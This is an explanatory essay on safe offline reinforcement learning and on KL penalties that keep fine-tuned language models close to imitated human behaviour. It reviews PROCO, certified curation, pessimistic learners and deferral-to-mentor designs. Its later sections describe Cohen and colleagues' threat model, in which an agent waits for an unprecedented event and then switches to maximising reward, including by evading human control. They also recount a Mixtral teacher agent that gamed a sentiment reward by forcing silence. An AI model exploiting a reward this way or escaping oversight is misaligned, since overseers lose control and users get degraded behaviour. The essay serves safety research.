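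PROCO then generates the unsafe examples the log lacks. It starts from a logged state, adds random noise to the action the current policy would take, and predicts the next state with the learned networks. If the safety program flags a state predicted by any of the five networks, PROCO adds the step to its training data as unsafe. It discards simulated steps that end safely. An existing safe-learning algorithm then uses the log and the simulated unsafe steps to learn which states lead to violations. It learns its policy from the logged actions.

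Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 simulated robot tasks, 12 with obstacles or other hazards to avoid and five with a speed limit. They removed all unsafe data from the training logs and combined PROCO with three existing algorithms, FISOR, LSPC and CAPS. The maximum allowed cost was 1.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks within the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 of 17 |
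| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 of 17 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 of 17 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 of 17 |

These are large reductions in cost, but the reward also fell a long way, to well below that of plain imitation. Staying within the limit doesn't mean avoiding all accidents. Xue and colleagues state the goal as zero cost, but they divide costs by ten before applying the limit. In their formal setup each unsafe step has a cost of one, so an average of 0.60 after the division means about six unsafe steps in each run.

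### Knowledge from the text and from the log

PROCO learns from the text what counts as an accident, and from the log how the robot moves and which actions the operators normally took. A cart program built this way would learn from the manager that the edge is dangerous, and from the drivers' data how far the cart rolls after braking.

In these tests, PROCO also relied on 100 unsafe samples per task, which Xue and colleagues kept to check the language model's program, and on the 10–30% target, which they chose themselves. The samples helped in a task where a two-legged robot has to stay below a speed of 2.3415. The sensor readings give the speed only at the end of each step, so a robot can break the limit during a step and finish below it. A program with a 5% safety margin caught 98 of the 100 unsafe samples, and one with a 10% margin caught 99, so the language model widened the margin to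 15%. Someone with only the written rule and a safe log could easily have kept the first version.

When Xue and colleagues gave the language model no feedback, FISOR with PROCO had an average cost of 1.45 and stayed within the limit on 8 tasks. With up to ten rounds of feedback, its average cost was 0.60 and it stayed within the limit on 15. So most of the reduction from FISOR's original 10.70 didn't depend on the unsafe samples, though much of the final reliability came from the feedback. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the samples from the effect of the 10–30% target.

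The simulated accidents are only as accurate as the networks that predict them, and those networks were fitted to safe steps, so they are extrapolating when they predict how the robot crosses into danger. PROCO's first guarantee assumes that the true next state is always among the networks' predictions, but Xue and colleagues admit that this is rarely the case. They therefore predict only one step ahead and use the stricter safety rule to move the danger line close enough to reach in one step. This seems sensible, since longer predictions made the robots less safe in the navigation tasks, where movement was harder to model.

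The method also depends on the person who writes the rule. If the manager mentions shelves and people but forgets the dock edge, the safety program will label driving off the edge as safe, and PROCO will generate no examples of the fall. Another warehouse with a barrier along the edge could have the same log and written rule, so the log and rule don't show whether a fall is possible.

### Certifying the training data

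*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) offers a statistical guarantee instead of a written rule. The method starts with a log that mixes safe and unsafe runs, where a run is unsafe if its total cost exceeds the limit. A labeller sees pairs of short clips and picks the safer clip from each pair. A network learns from these choices to score whole runs for safety. The method then selects the highest-scoring runs and trains a policy to imitate them.

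To check the selection, the labeller judges 200 runs drawn at random from the whole log, saying only whether each exceeded the limit. Suppose the log has 1,000 runs and the method selects the best 150. About 30 of those will be among the judged runs. If more than a quarter of the 150 were unsafe, the chance of finding four or fewer unsafe runs among the 30 would be at most about 7%, so the method certifies the selection at the 10% level when there are four or fewer. The chance of finding five or fewer could be as high as 16%, so the method does not certify the selection when there are five.

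The method begins with the top 15% of runs and tries larger selections until one fails the test. The guarantee is

P(the method certifies a selection, and more than a share α of it is unsafe) ≤ δ

Haroon and Fleming mostly set α at 25% and δ at 10%. The probability comes from the random choice of runs to judge. It holds for each use of the method separately and doesn't require the scores to be accurate. If the scores are poor, the method usually certifies nothing.

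The guarantee keeps the chance that the method issues a certificate and the certificate is wrong below 10%. Once a certificate has been issued, the chance that it is wrong can be much higher. On one task, the method issued certificates in fewer than 1% of repeated draws, and all of them were wrong, but the guarantee still held because they were so rare. Haroon and Fleming recommend reporting how often the method would certify alongside the certificate, which seems essential.

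The certificate covers the selected training data but does not limit the cost of the policy trained on them. In one comparison, Haroon and Fleming trained policies to imitate only safe runs, meaning those within the cost limit, and the policies still exceeded the limit on three of 20 tasks. On one of these, a swimming robot had an average cost of about 37 against a limit of 20. Their own method averaged 59 on that task, although only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe.

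Cleaner data still often helped. The method's policies stayed within the limit on 12 of 15 tasks, though it issued certificates on only four of them. Haroon and Fleming also trained another learning algorithm, CDT, on the certified selections, and all 36 runs stayed within the limit. CDT exceeded the limit by nearly 50% when it learned from the full logs of the two navigation tasks among these four.

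The cart's log would easily pass the test, since a labeller would find no unsafe runs. The certificate would be correct, but the program's accident rate at the dock edge could still be anything up to 100%. To bound a new policy's accident rate directly, someone has to run the policy and count the accidents. Haroon and Fleming did this in simulation. Averaged over the 15 tasks, they estimated that their method's policies had a 22.4% chance of exceeding the limit in a run, compared with 62.7% for policies that imitated the whole log.

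### Staying upright with the wrong reward

A learner can also avoid accidents without a model of what is unsafe if it is pessimistic enough to stay close to safe data. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that this could work even when the rewards in the log were wrong. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers, or their negatives, and trained about 16,000 agents, including those used for comparison.

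In one task, a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling for up to 1,000 steps. The table shows how many steps the robot stayed up on average after learning from two logs of different quality with ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm.

| Behaviour or training reward | Log of random actions | Log of middling skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logged behaviour | 22 | 457 |
| Imitation | 93 | 541 |
| True reward | 79 | 808 |
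| True reward, falls removed | 567 | 840 |
| Zero reward | 714 | 1,000 |
| Random reward | 553 | 999 |
| Negative reward | 959 | 998 |

The robot stayed up longest when its reward was unrelated to hopping or favored the opposite. Before training on these wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the final steps in which the robot fell, which explains part of the result. With the true reward, this deletion alone raised the result on the random log from 79 steps to 567.

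Once falls are removed from the log, the record of a run that ended in a fall stops before the fall. A pessimistic learner gives a low value to places where the log ends, so it avoids actions that lead there. It can stay within recorded states for 1,000 steps only by staying upright. An imitator, by contrast, copies recorded actions one at a time and can follow a run to the point where the record stops. In principle, the same mechanism also protects the pessimistic learner from states where an operator had to step in, because the log doesn't continue past them.

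Li and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the log covers only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within the log's support. Then a sufficiently pessimistic learner with enough data will, with high probability, visit only safe states, whatever rewards are in the log. This fits the accident-rate calculation, because the learner stays safe by keeping to where it has evidence and doesn't need to predict anything about the dock edge.

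The result depends heavily on the log, and also on the algorithm. In a task with a two-legged running robot, where every recorded run lasted 1,000 steps, learners trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation, because staying within the data didn't favour good behaviour. Learners also depended more on correct rewards when the logs came from a varied mix of policies. With zero rewards, CQL, another popular method, kept a walking robot upright for only 105 steps, although the logged behaviour lasted 840.

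Li and colleagues also tried the idea on 16 logs from a safety benchmark, after deleting every step with a cost. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on five of the eight tasks with the simpler of two robots. They describe these results as preliminary.

The later PROCO experiments also used logs without violations, so they are an indirect test. The six earlier methods that Xue and colleagues ran, including imitation, stayed within the limit in only seven of 102 combinations of method and task. This shows that safe data alone don't make offline learning safe, but it doesn't refute Li and colleagues, because ATAC wasn't among the six. Xue and colleagues also set a stricter limit, allowing a cost of ten in each run compared with about 34 for Li and colleagues. ATAC's lowest cost on the eight tasks was about 17, so it would have failed the stricter limit on all of them.

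Like Ni and colleagues, Li and colleagues tuned their learners in the simulator, trying up to four settings for each pessimistic algorithm and keeping the best. For the hopping robot, they chose the settings by its true score, so the learners trained on wrong rewards had some indirect help from the correct reward.

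## Keeping a language model close to imitated human behaviour

The pessimistic robots in Li and colleagues' experiments stayed upright because they kept close to what the log contained. Developers of language models have relied on a similar idea. A language model first learns from a huge log of text, mostly written by people, to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word. At this stage it imitates this text, and developers call it the *base model*. They then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning. The reward may come from another model that predicts how people would rate an answer, or from a program that checks whether the answer is correct.

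These rewards are imperfect, and a model fine-tuned for reward alone can produce strange text that scores well. A common countermeasure is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the model departs from the base model. The base model imitates people, so a model that stays close to it shouldn't write things people would never write.

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this reasoning fails for capable agents, because the base model only approximates the people it imitates. The log doesn't determine how people would behave in situations missing from it, just as it doesn't determine the payout of lever C, and a reward-seeking agent can exploit the base model's uncertainty about that behaviour.

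### What a departure costs

The penalty is usually the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For a single choice, with π as the fine-tuned policy and b as the base model, it is

KL(π ‖ b) = Σₐ π(a) × ln( π(a) / b(a) )

With the natural logarithm, KL divergence is measured in units called *nats*. Suppose the base model gives an act a probability of 1/100. A policy that always takes the act has a divergence from the base model of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, and one that takes it half the time has a divergence of about 1.6 nats. The divergence from a trusted human who would never take the act is infinite for any policy that sometimes takes it, however rarely, because the human's probability is zero.

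The KL divergence between the trained model and the base model over a whole conversation is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the trained model's conversations. Ten nats are enough for the trained model to always produce a pattern of behaviour that the base model would produce once in about 22,000 conversations, because e¹⁰ is about 22,026.

Fine-tuning looks for the policy with the highest value of

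average reward − λ × KL(π ‖ b)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.1, taking the 1-in-100 act for certain costs 0.46, so it is worthwhile if it raises the average reward by more than that. The order of the two policies matters, since KL(π ‖ b) and KL(b ‖ π) generally differ. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), popular training software uses the order shown here by default.

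Limiting a program's divergence from a trusted human would be a good safeguard if developers could measure that divergence directly, because any finite limit would rule out every act that the human never takes. A limit on total variation distance, which some offline learners use to stay close to a log, doesn't rule out these acts. For example, a limit of 0.05 lets a program raise the probability of a forbidden act from zero to 5%. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected reward, even when the program is held close to a perfectly trustworthy human.

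The KL limit has to be tight for acts that the human takes very rarely. An act with a one-in-a-billion chance under the human's policy can still reach a probability of almost 6% with a limit of 1 nat, and about 0.7% with a limit of 0.1 nats.

### Close to the imitator but not to the human

KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, a rule that holds for ordinary distances. For example, if a café is within a kilometre of a station, and the station is within a kilometre of a museum, the café is at most two kilometres from the museum.

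To prove this, take any small number ε, and suppose the trusted human h never takes a certain act. The base model b takes it with probability ε/2, and the fine-tuned policy π is identical to the base model. Then

KL(π ‖ b) = 0

KL(h ‖ b) = ln( 1 / (1 − ε/2) ), which is less than ε

KL(π ‖ h) = ∞

The last divergence is infinite because π sometimes takes an act that h never takes. When ε is 0.02, the base model takes that act 1% of the time. The human's divergence from the base model is then only 0.01 nats and the fine-tuned policy's is zero, but the fine-tuned policy's divergence from the human is still infinite.

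Training an imitator makes KL(h ‖ b) small, because it penalises the model for giving a low probability to what people did, but it only weakly discourages a 1% probability on something nobody does.

As an imitator sees more demonstrations in a familiar situation, it assigns less probability to acts that never occur there. A simple rule, due to Laplace, estimates the probability of an act that never occurred in n trials as 1/(n + 2). Under this rule, a policy that is certain to take the act diverges from the imitator by about 6.9 nats after 1,000 trials and 13.8 after a million. In a situation that has never come up, n is zero and the divergence is only about 0.7 nats, no matter how many demonstrations the imitator has seen elsewhere.

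### Waiting for something new

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses *Solomonoff induction*. The imitator considers every computer program that could be producing the human's actions. A program of length ℓ bits starts with weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight, which is a precise version of Occam's razor. The imitator then uses Bayes' rule to favour the programs that predicted the demonstrations well.

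Suppose a human has played the lever machine for years under a green lamp and pulled only A and B. Then the lamp turns red for the first time. Every program in the imitator's collection has a twin that does the same thing until the lamp turns red and then pulls C forever.

The twin is a little longer because it has to describe the red lamp and what to do next. If this takes 20 extra bits, the twin starts with about a millionth of the original program's weight. The two programs make identical predictions while the lamp is green, so the demonstrations can't change the ratio of their weights. A log without C leaves the odds between the good and bad worlds unchanged for the same reason.

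Every program has such a twin, so together the twins hold at least about a millionth of the total weight. When the lamp turns red, the imitator therefore gives "pull C forever" a probability of at least about one in a million. An agent that adopts this policy has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9 nats. This limit stays the same however long the agent pulls C, so over 10,000 pulls the average is at most about 0.0014 nats per pull.

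In the theorem, the twin switches to a policy π\* that earns close to the maximum possible reward. Its extra length is at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) + d

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something. U is the rule for adding up rewards, and E is the unprecedented event. The twin finds π\* by searching for a policy that is worth more than a target v, and ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code that ties the parts together. The imitator gives any later sequence of actions at least 2 to the power of −Δ times its probability under π\*, so

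KL(π\* ‖ b) ≤ Δ × ln 2

(The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead, which gives a looser limit that is also true.)

The problem is worst for simple policies, because a short description means a small Δ. A policy that maximises reward can have a short description even if its behaviour is complex. "Search for whatever earns the most reward" takes little code, though running it may take an enormous amount of computation.

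An agent with a limited KL budget can also imitate the base model, which uses none of the budget, until something unprecedented happens, and then use all of it to switch to different behaviour. Cohen and colleagues are most concerned about an agent that could get the maximum reward by evading human control and setting its own reward. Their argument requires that such strategies exist, that nothing safer gets nearly as much reward, and that the agent is clever enough to find them. The people in the training data may never have done anything similar, but that doesn't increase the KL divergence needed to switch.

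The theorem doesn't show that every KL limit fails. The code for a search and for Bayes' rule has some length, and if Δ came to 1,000 bits, the KL divergence could be as high as 693 nats. A developer who allowed 20 nats in total would learn little from that bound. The true divergence might be lower, but the theorem doesn't give it. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a fairly tight limit over the agent's whole lifetime is necessary, which seems a fair reading.

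### Why more demonstrations help so slowly

The formula for Δ doesn't include the number of demonstrations. More data help only by leaving fewer simple events that the imitator hasn't seen. Once the imitator has seen how people behave under a red lamp, an agent has to wait for a different event, which may take longer to describe.

New events that are simple to describe run out extremely slowly. One such event is the number of steps reaching 2^20, which happens after about a million steps. A program needs the number 20 to specify it, and 20 takes five binary digits. The next such milestone always arrives by the time the history has doubled in length. After about a trillion steps, an agent can use 2^40, and 40 takes six binary digits. A million times as much experience therefore adds roughly one bit, or 0.7 nats, to the length of the event's description.

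Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result. As time passes, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps. This result alone doesn't show that an opportunity will come soon, because the event may be far in the future, possibly after the agent has stopped running. But the powers of two show that the wait for a fairly simple event needn't be long compared with the history so far.

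A step counter is an artificial trigger, and a real imitator might give almost no weight to the possibility that people change their behaviour at step 1,048,576. Cohen and colleagues give self-driving cars as a practical parallel, since developers with enormous datasets keep encountering road conditions that nobody has recorded.

### The teacher that stopped talking

Real language models don't run Solomonoff induction. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that they described in 2024 as nearly state of the art. It is now far behind the strongest models.

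Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the Mixtral base model wrote the student's replies. A separate program scored each reply from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, and that score was the agent's reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens. The same base model was also the imitator that the agent had to stay close to.

The researchers first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty per token. The agent ignored a weak penalty once it found a high-reward strategy, and it never started to learn under a strong one. They therefore built the agent so that its total KL divergence over a conversation could not exceed a set limit of 10 or 20 nats. They ran three agents with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

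With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. If the student also said nothing, the sentiment score was a neutral 0.5, and empty replies are so short that many of them fit into 256 tokens. The agent used much of its budget early on to establish a pattern of silence. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it couldn't force the student into silence, but it used nearly all its budget trying and had moderate success.

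The researchers asked another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts. This table shows which teacher it preferred and how often.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

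Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversation to 512 tokens and retrained the agents with the same total budget, which halved the average budget per token. The share of empty messages from the teacher stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. A longer conversation leaves more time after the switch, when silence adds little to the divergence. Developers who watch only the divergence per token could therefore miss a large change in behaviour, and Cohen and colleagues advise them to consider the total.

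An agent allowed to diverge from the base model by 10 nats can do with certainty what the base model would do about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If so, the agent is further from the people who wrote the data than from the base model. Their view is a plausible guess about the training data, not a measurement.

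They also limit their claims about the experiment, which shows a reward-seeking agent steering an imitator into simple behaviour while keeping the KL divergence small. It doesn't show that policies with nearly the maximum reward tend to be simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the sentiment score. They consider both the base model and the fine-tuning too weak to produce the failure in the theorem, and describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic. Shy students are also not unprecedented, so the experiment provides little evidence about the part of the theorem that depends on novelty.

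### Recipes with and without the penalty

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) still state in the abstract of the published version of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all current cutting-edge language models have a KL penalty, but by then this claim was too broad.

Many recent methods for training models to reason build on GRPO, which samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The original GRPO includes a KL penalty, but DAPO, a popular variant, omits it, as *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) explains. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training models to write very long answers, follows DAPO in removing the penalty. The training objective in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) also omits it, while *DeepTool* (2026) keeps the term in its formula but sets its strength to zero.

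Others still use it. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system that helps with scientific peer review, uses a KL penalty of strength 0.1 to prevent over-optimisation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a leading open model, describes a penalty whose best strength depends on the subject. In mathematics, a weak penalty or none sometimes works better. These recipes show that the penalty is no longer universal, but not what the developers of the leading closed models do.

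Dropping the penalty can make a model worse at some tasks. *APO* (2025) reports that a model that handles both images and text learned faster and scored higher on a reasoning test without the penalty, but scored consistently lower on general benchmarks. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing a KL term made GRPO collapse when rewards were rare. But that term kept each model close to a recent version of itself, and the models had learned from scratch, so the result is not evidence about keeping a model close to human behaviour.

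To guard against sudden changes, DAPO stops reinforcing a token once its probability is 28% higher than in the version of the model that generated the answer. But that version is updated during training, so small changes can add up. If a token's probability rose by 28% in each of 18 rounds, it would go from 1% to about 85%.

Cohen and colleagues argue that keeping a model close to an imitator doesn't reliably protect against a flawed reward. Training without the penalty doesn't answer their argument, because it removes even that unreliable protection. Leaving the penalty out is easier to defend in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, than in tasks where the reward is someone's guess about what people want.

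### An imitator that is too confident

The problems so far arise because the imitator gives some probability to acts the human would never take. An imitator can also be too certain in situations where it has no data. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem in simulated robots that learned by trial and error with a KL penalty for departing from an imitator of an expert.

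For a robot, an action is a set of numbers, such as the forces on its joints. The imitator was a neural network that predicted an average action and a spread around it. The spread was correctly small near the demonstrations, but it fell almost to zero further away, where it should have grown. Training had taught the network to fit the expert's actions, but had not rewarded it for predicting a wider spread away from the demonstrations.

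The KL penalty includes the term

(μ_π − μ_b)² / (2σ_b²)

where μ_π and μ_b are the average actions of the learner and the imitator, and σ_b is the imitator's spread. If the averages differ by 0.5 and the spread is 0.5, this term is 0.5 nats. If the spread is 0.05, it is 50 nats. The learner then has to copy the imitator's guess, even where the guess is poor, and the huge penalties can make training unstable.

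In one task, a simulated hand had to open a door, with 25 demonstrations to learn from. Rudner and colleagues gave several imitators the same average actions, which alone succeeded about 80% of the time, and varied only how they calculated the spread. With neural-network methods, including ensembles of several networks, the learners succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse. With a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data, they succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The networks already had a minimum spread, so setting a minimum isn't enough, and the spread also has to be larger where the imitator has less data.

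This solution would be hard to apply to a language model, since the computation needed to evaluate a Gaussian process grows with the square of the number of data points. It also conflicts with what Cohen and colleagues want, because a wide spread in unfamiliar places weakens the penalty there and encourages the learner to explore. Exploration is useful for a simulated hand, which does no harm when it drops the door handle, but for an agent that could cause a catastrophe, this freedom to explore is the danger the theorem describes.

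### Withholding probability and asking

In an unfamiliar situation, an imitator can leave some of its probability unassigned and have the human act, instead of making a confident guess or spreading its probability over many actions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) propose such an imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*.

The imitator has a collection of models of the human, each weighted by how well it has predicted the human's actions. It ranks them by weight and considers any model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those above it. With weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01 and α at 0.05, it considers the first three but not the fourth, which would need a weight of at least 0.05.

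For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it. Suppose there are two such models.

| | Pull A | Pull B | Ask the human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model | 70% | 30% | – |
| The other model | 40% | 60% | – |
| Imitator | 40% | 30% | 30% |

The lowest probabilities add up to 70%, so the imitator asks the human to choose the other 30% of the time. If the lamp turns red and one model is certain of A while the other is certain of C, both lowest probabilities are zero and the imitator always asks. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda took the idea of guarding against several plausible models from Cohen and Hutter's agent, which seeks reward under a mentor's supervision.

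Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to use this imitator as the base policy in the KL penalty. Suppose the true model of the human is among those it takes seriously. The imitator then never gives an action a higher probability than the human does. A lower probability in the denominator can only raise the divergence, so

KL(π ‖ imitator) ≥ KL(π ‖ human)

A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the human. If the human would never pull C under a red lamp, the imitator gives that action zero probability, and any policy with a finite penalty must avoid it. The twin programs no longer help the agent, because one credible model that gives C zero probability is enough to rule it out.

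The probability that the true model stays among the serious ones forever is at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in 100 million, that probability is at least 99%.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that the questions become rarer. The expected sum, over all time, of the cube of the probability of asking is at most

(number of actions) × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

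The sum is finite, so the imitator can't keep asking at a steady rate forever. But with two actions and the values of α and w above, the bound on the sum is about 5 × 10³¹, which is too large to be reassuring in practice. The researchers call the bound's dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether a better one is possible.

In a small example they did much better. An imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, using about half a million possible models of the human agent. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help about 487 times on average (roughly 4% of the times a client wanted a restaurant). No client quit in any of the 20 runs. The half-million models included the true model of the human, and each consisted of only 12 numbers.

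### What stops anyone from building it

Nobody knows how to run this imitator at the scale of a language model, because it has to compare an enormous number of possible models of human behaviour and developers normally train one network at a time. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of networks may be a step towards it. They hesitate to recommend one where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the plausible kinds of human behaviour. If every network makes the same mistake, they don't disagree, so the imitator doesn't ask for help. Rudner and colleagues' ensembles were also too confident away from the demonstrations, which adds to the doubt.

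Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's guarantee also requires the collection to contain an exact model of the human, which they admit is often unrealistic. They hope a close approximation would be enough, but haven't proved it. Developers would also have to choose α without knowing the weight of the true model. If α is too large, the imitator may discard the true model, and if it is too small, the imitator keeps so many models that it constantly asks the human for help.

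Cohen and colleagues' fine-tuned agent must be able to decline to act, because in some situations every action may have an infinite penalty. A human then has to be available to help. A system that answers millions of people at once would need a great many human helpers, at least at the start.

Even a working version might be less useful than developers want. In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. According to another comment, people can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps towards it. Cohen and colleagues largely accept this limitation, and aim for a system that is somewhat better than people and avoids catastrophe. If such a system reached a promising step that no chemist would take, it would have to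 hand the decision to a chemist, who would probably choose something more familiar.

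## A pessimistic agent that defers to a mentor

The imitator that asks for help aims only to act as its human would, so it has no reason to do better. Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that does pursue reward. It plans for the worst of the worlds it considers plausible, and it can hand any decision to a mentor. They prove that if the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never be the first to make a given thing happen, even if that thing is a catastrophe its designers never thought of.

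Unlike the logs in earlier sections, this agent's record keeps growing, but it still can't show what follows an action that neither the agent nor the mentor has taken. In a comment on Cohen and Hutter's paper, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes a simple way to reduce the risk, which is to detect new situations and do something safe in them, such as deferring to a human. Designers typically build a separate detector for new situations, but Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't need one because its pessimism already makes it give anything new a low score.

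### How the agent decides

The agent has a finite or infinite list of *world-models*. Each one is a guess at the environment that gives the probability of every possible observation and reward after any history and any next action. A world-model can depend on the whole history, so the list can include a model of a machine that works for years and then breaks. Every model starts with a positive weight, and the weights add up to one. After each step, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

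To choose an action, the agent keeps the highest-weighted models, adding them in order until their combined weight exceeds a share β. It then calculates how much reward each policy would earn on average in each of these models, discounting later rewards and scaling the total to lie between 0 and 1. A policy's worst-case value is the lowest of these figures, and the agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case value.

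Suppose the agent is playing the lever machine and has three world-models left.

| World-model | Weight | Value of always pulling A | Value of always pulling C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C always pays | 0.70 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| C usually pays | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C jams the machine | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0 |

With β at 0.90, the agent keeps the first two models, which have a combined weight of 0.95. C is worth at least 0.8 in both, so the agent pulls C. With β at 0.96, the agent must also keep the third model. C's worst-case value is then 0, so the agent pulls A. An agent that maximised its average reward would pull C, which is worth 0.9 on average.

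The agent also has a list of *mentor-models*, which are guesses about how the mentor chooses actions. It updates their weights only when the mentor acts. At each step, it draws one world-model and one mentor-model with probability proportional to their weights, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action.

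For example, the margin could be drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. If the agent's worst-case value is 0.6 and the imagined mentor would earn 1.0, the agent defers with 20% probability. If the imagined mentor would earn 0.6 or less, the agent acts for itself. The agent therefore defers more often when the mentor is more likely to earn much more.

The agent always defers when every policy has a worst-case value of zero. To keep it from deferring forever, the designers have to keep the real rewards above some small positive amount. For example, a losing pull might pay a hundredth of a coin. In an online summary of Cohen and Hutter, Cohen writes that breaking this rule would affect only the results about the agent's performance, not those about safety.

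### The rival world

An *event* here is a set of histories that each end in an action. It happens when somebody's action completes one of those histories. "Somebody pulls C under a red lamp" is an event, and it is an *unprecedented event* until somebody does so.

Let μ be the true environment and E any event that hasn't happened yet. Let μ_E be an environment that is identical to μ until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Cohen and Hutter prove their theorem by showing that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never drops μ_E from the models it keeps.

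The rival has to be on the agent's list of world-models. Cohen and Hutter include every world-model that a program can run within some budget of time and memory. A program for the rival runs μ, checks at each step whether E has happened, and switches to zero reward if it has. If μ leaves enough time and memory for the check, the rival also fits within the budget.

Until E happens, both worlds make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed, like an analyst's odds between the good and bad worlds. Let w(μ) be the true world's starting weight, and let c_E be the rival's starting weight divided by w(μ). Until E happens, the rival's current weight is c_E times the true world's.

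The next step is to show that the true world's weight is unlikely to fall very far. Suppose its weight is w just before some outcome x. The true world gives x a probability of μ(x), and the weighted average of all the models gives it m(x). By Bayes' rule, the true world's new weight is w × μ(x)/m(x), so one divided by the new weight is

m(x) / (w × μ(x))

The true probability of outcome x is μ(x), so the average of one divided by the true world's new weight is the sum of m(x)/w over the possible outcomes, which is at most 1/w. One divided by the true world's weight therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a game that doesn't favour the gambler. By Doob's inequality, the gambler has at most a one in c chance of ever multiplying their money by c, so the true world's weight has at most a one in c chance of ever falling to 1/c of where it started.

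The models the agent leaves out have a combined weight of less than 1 − β, so it can't leave out a rival that weighs more than that. While it keeps the rival, any action that completes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent prefers another policy if one has a positive worst-case value and otherwise lets the mentor decide, so it doesn't cause E in either case.

The agent can therefore be the first to cause E only if the rival's weight has fallen to 1 − β or less. The true world's weight would then have fallen from w(μ) to (1 − β)/c_E, and Doob's inequality limits the chance of that. This gives

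P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w(μ))

The proof holds even if nobody has told the agent what E is, or even thought of E, because the list already includes a rival for every event that a program can check with little enough computation.

### One in ten million

Suppose w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001, so their product is one in 100,000. To be 99% sure that the agent won't be the first to cause E, the designers need 1 − β, the share of belief that the agent ignores, divided by that product to be at most 0.01. So 1 − β can be at most one in ten million.

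| Share of belief ignored (1 − β) | Guaranteed chance that the agent never causes E first |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | none |
| 1 in 100,000 | none |
| 1 in a million | 90% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.9% |

The theorem gives no guarantee for an agent that ignores 1% of its belief, even though such an agent sounds very cautious. The agent may still be safe in practice, since the theorem only gives a lower limit on the probability of safety.

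Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make all the decisions at first. The agent would learn from what it sees, and w(μ) would effectively be much larger by the time the agent took over. If w(μ) rose to 0.5, ignoring one part in 200,000 would be enough. But c_E can't improve this way, because watching the mentor avoid E doesn't change the ratio between the two worlds.

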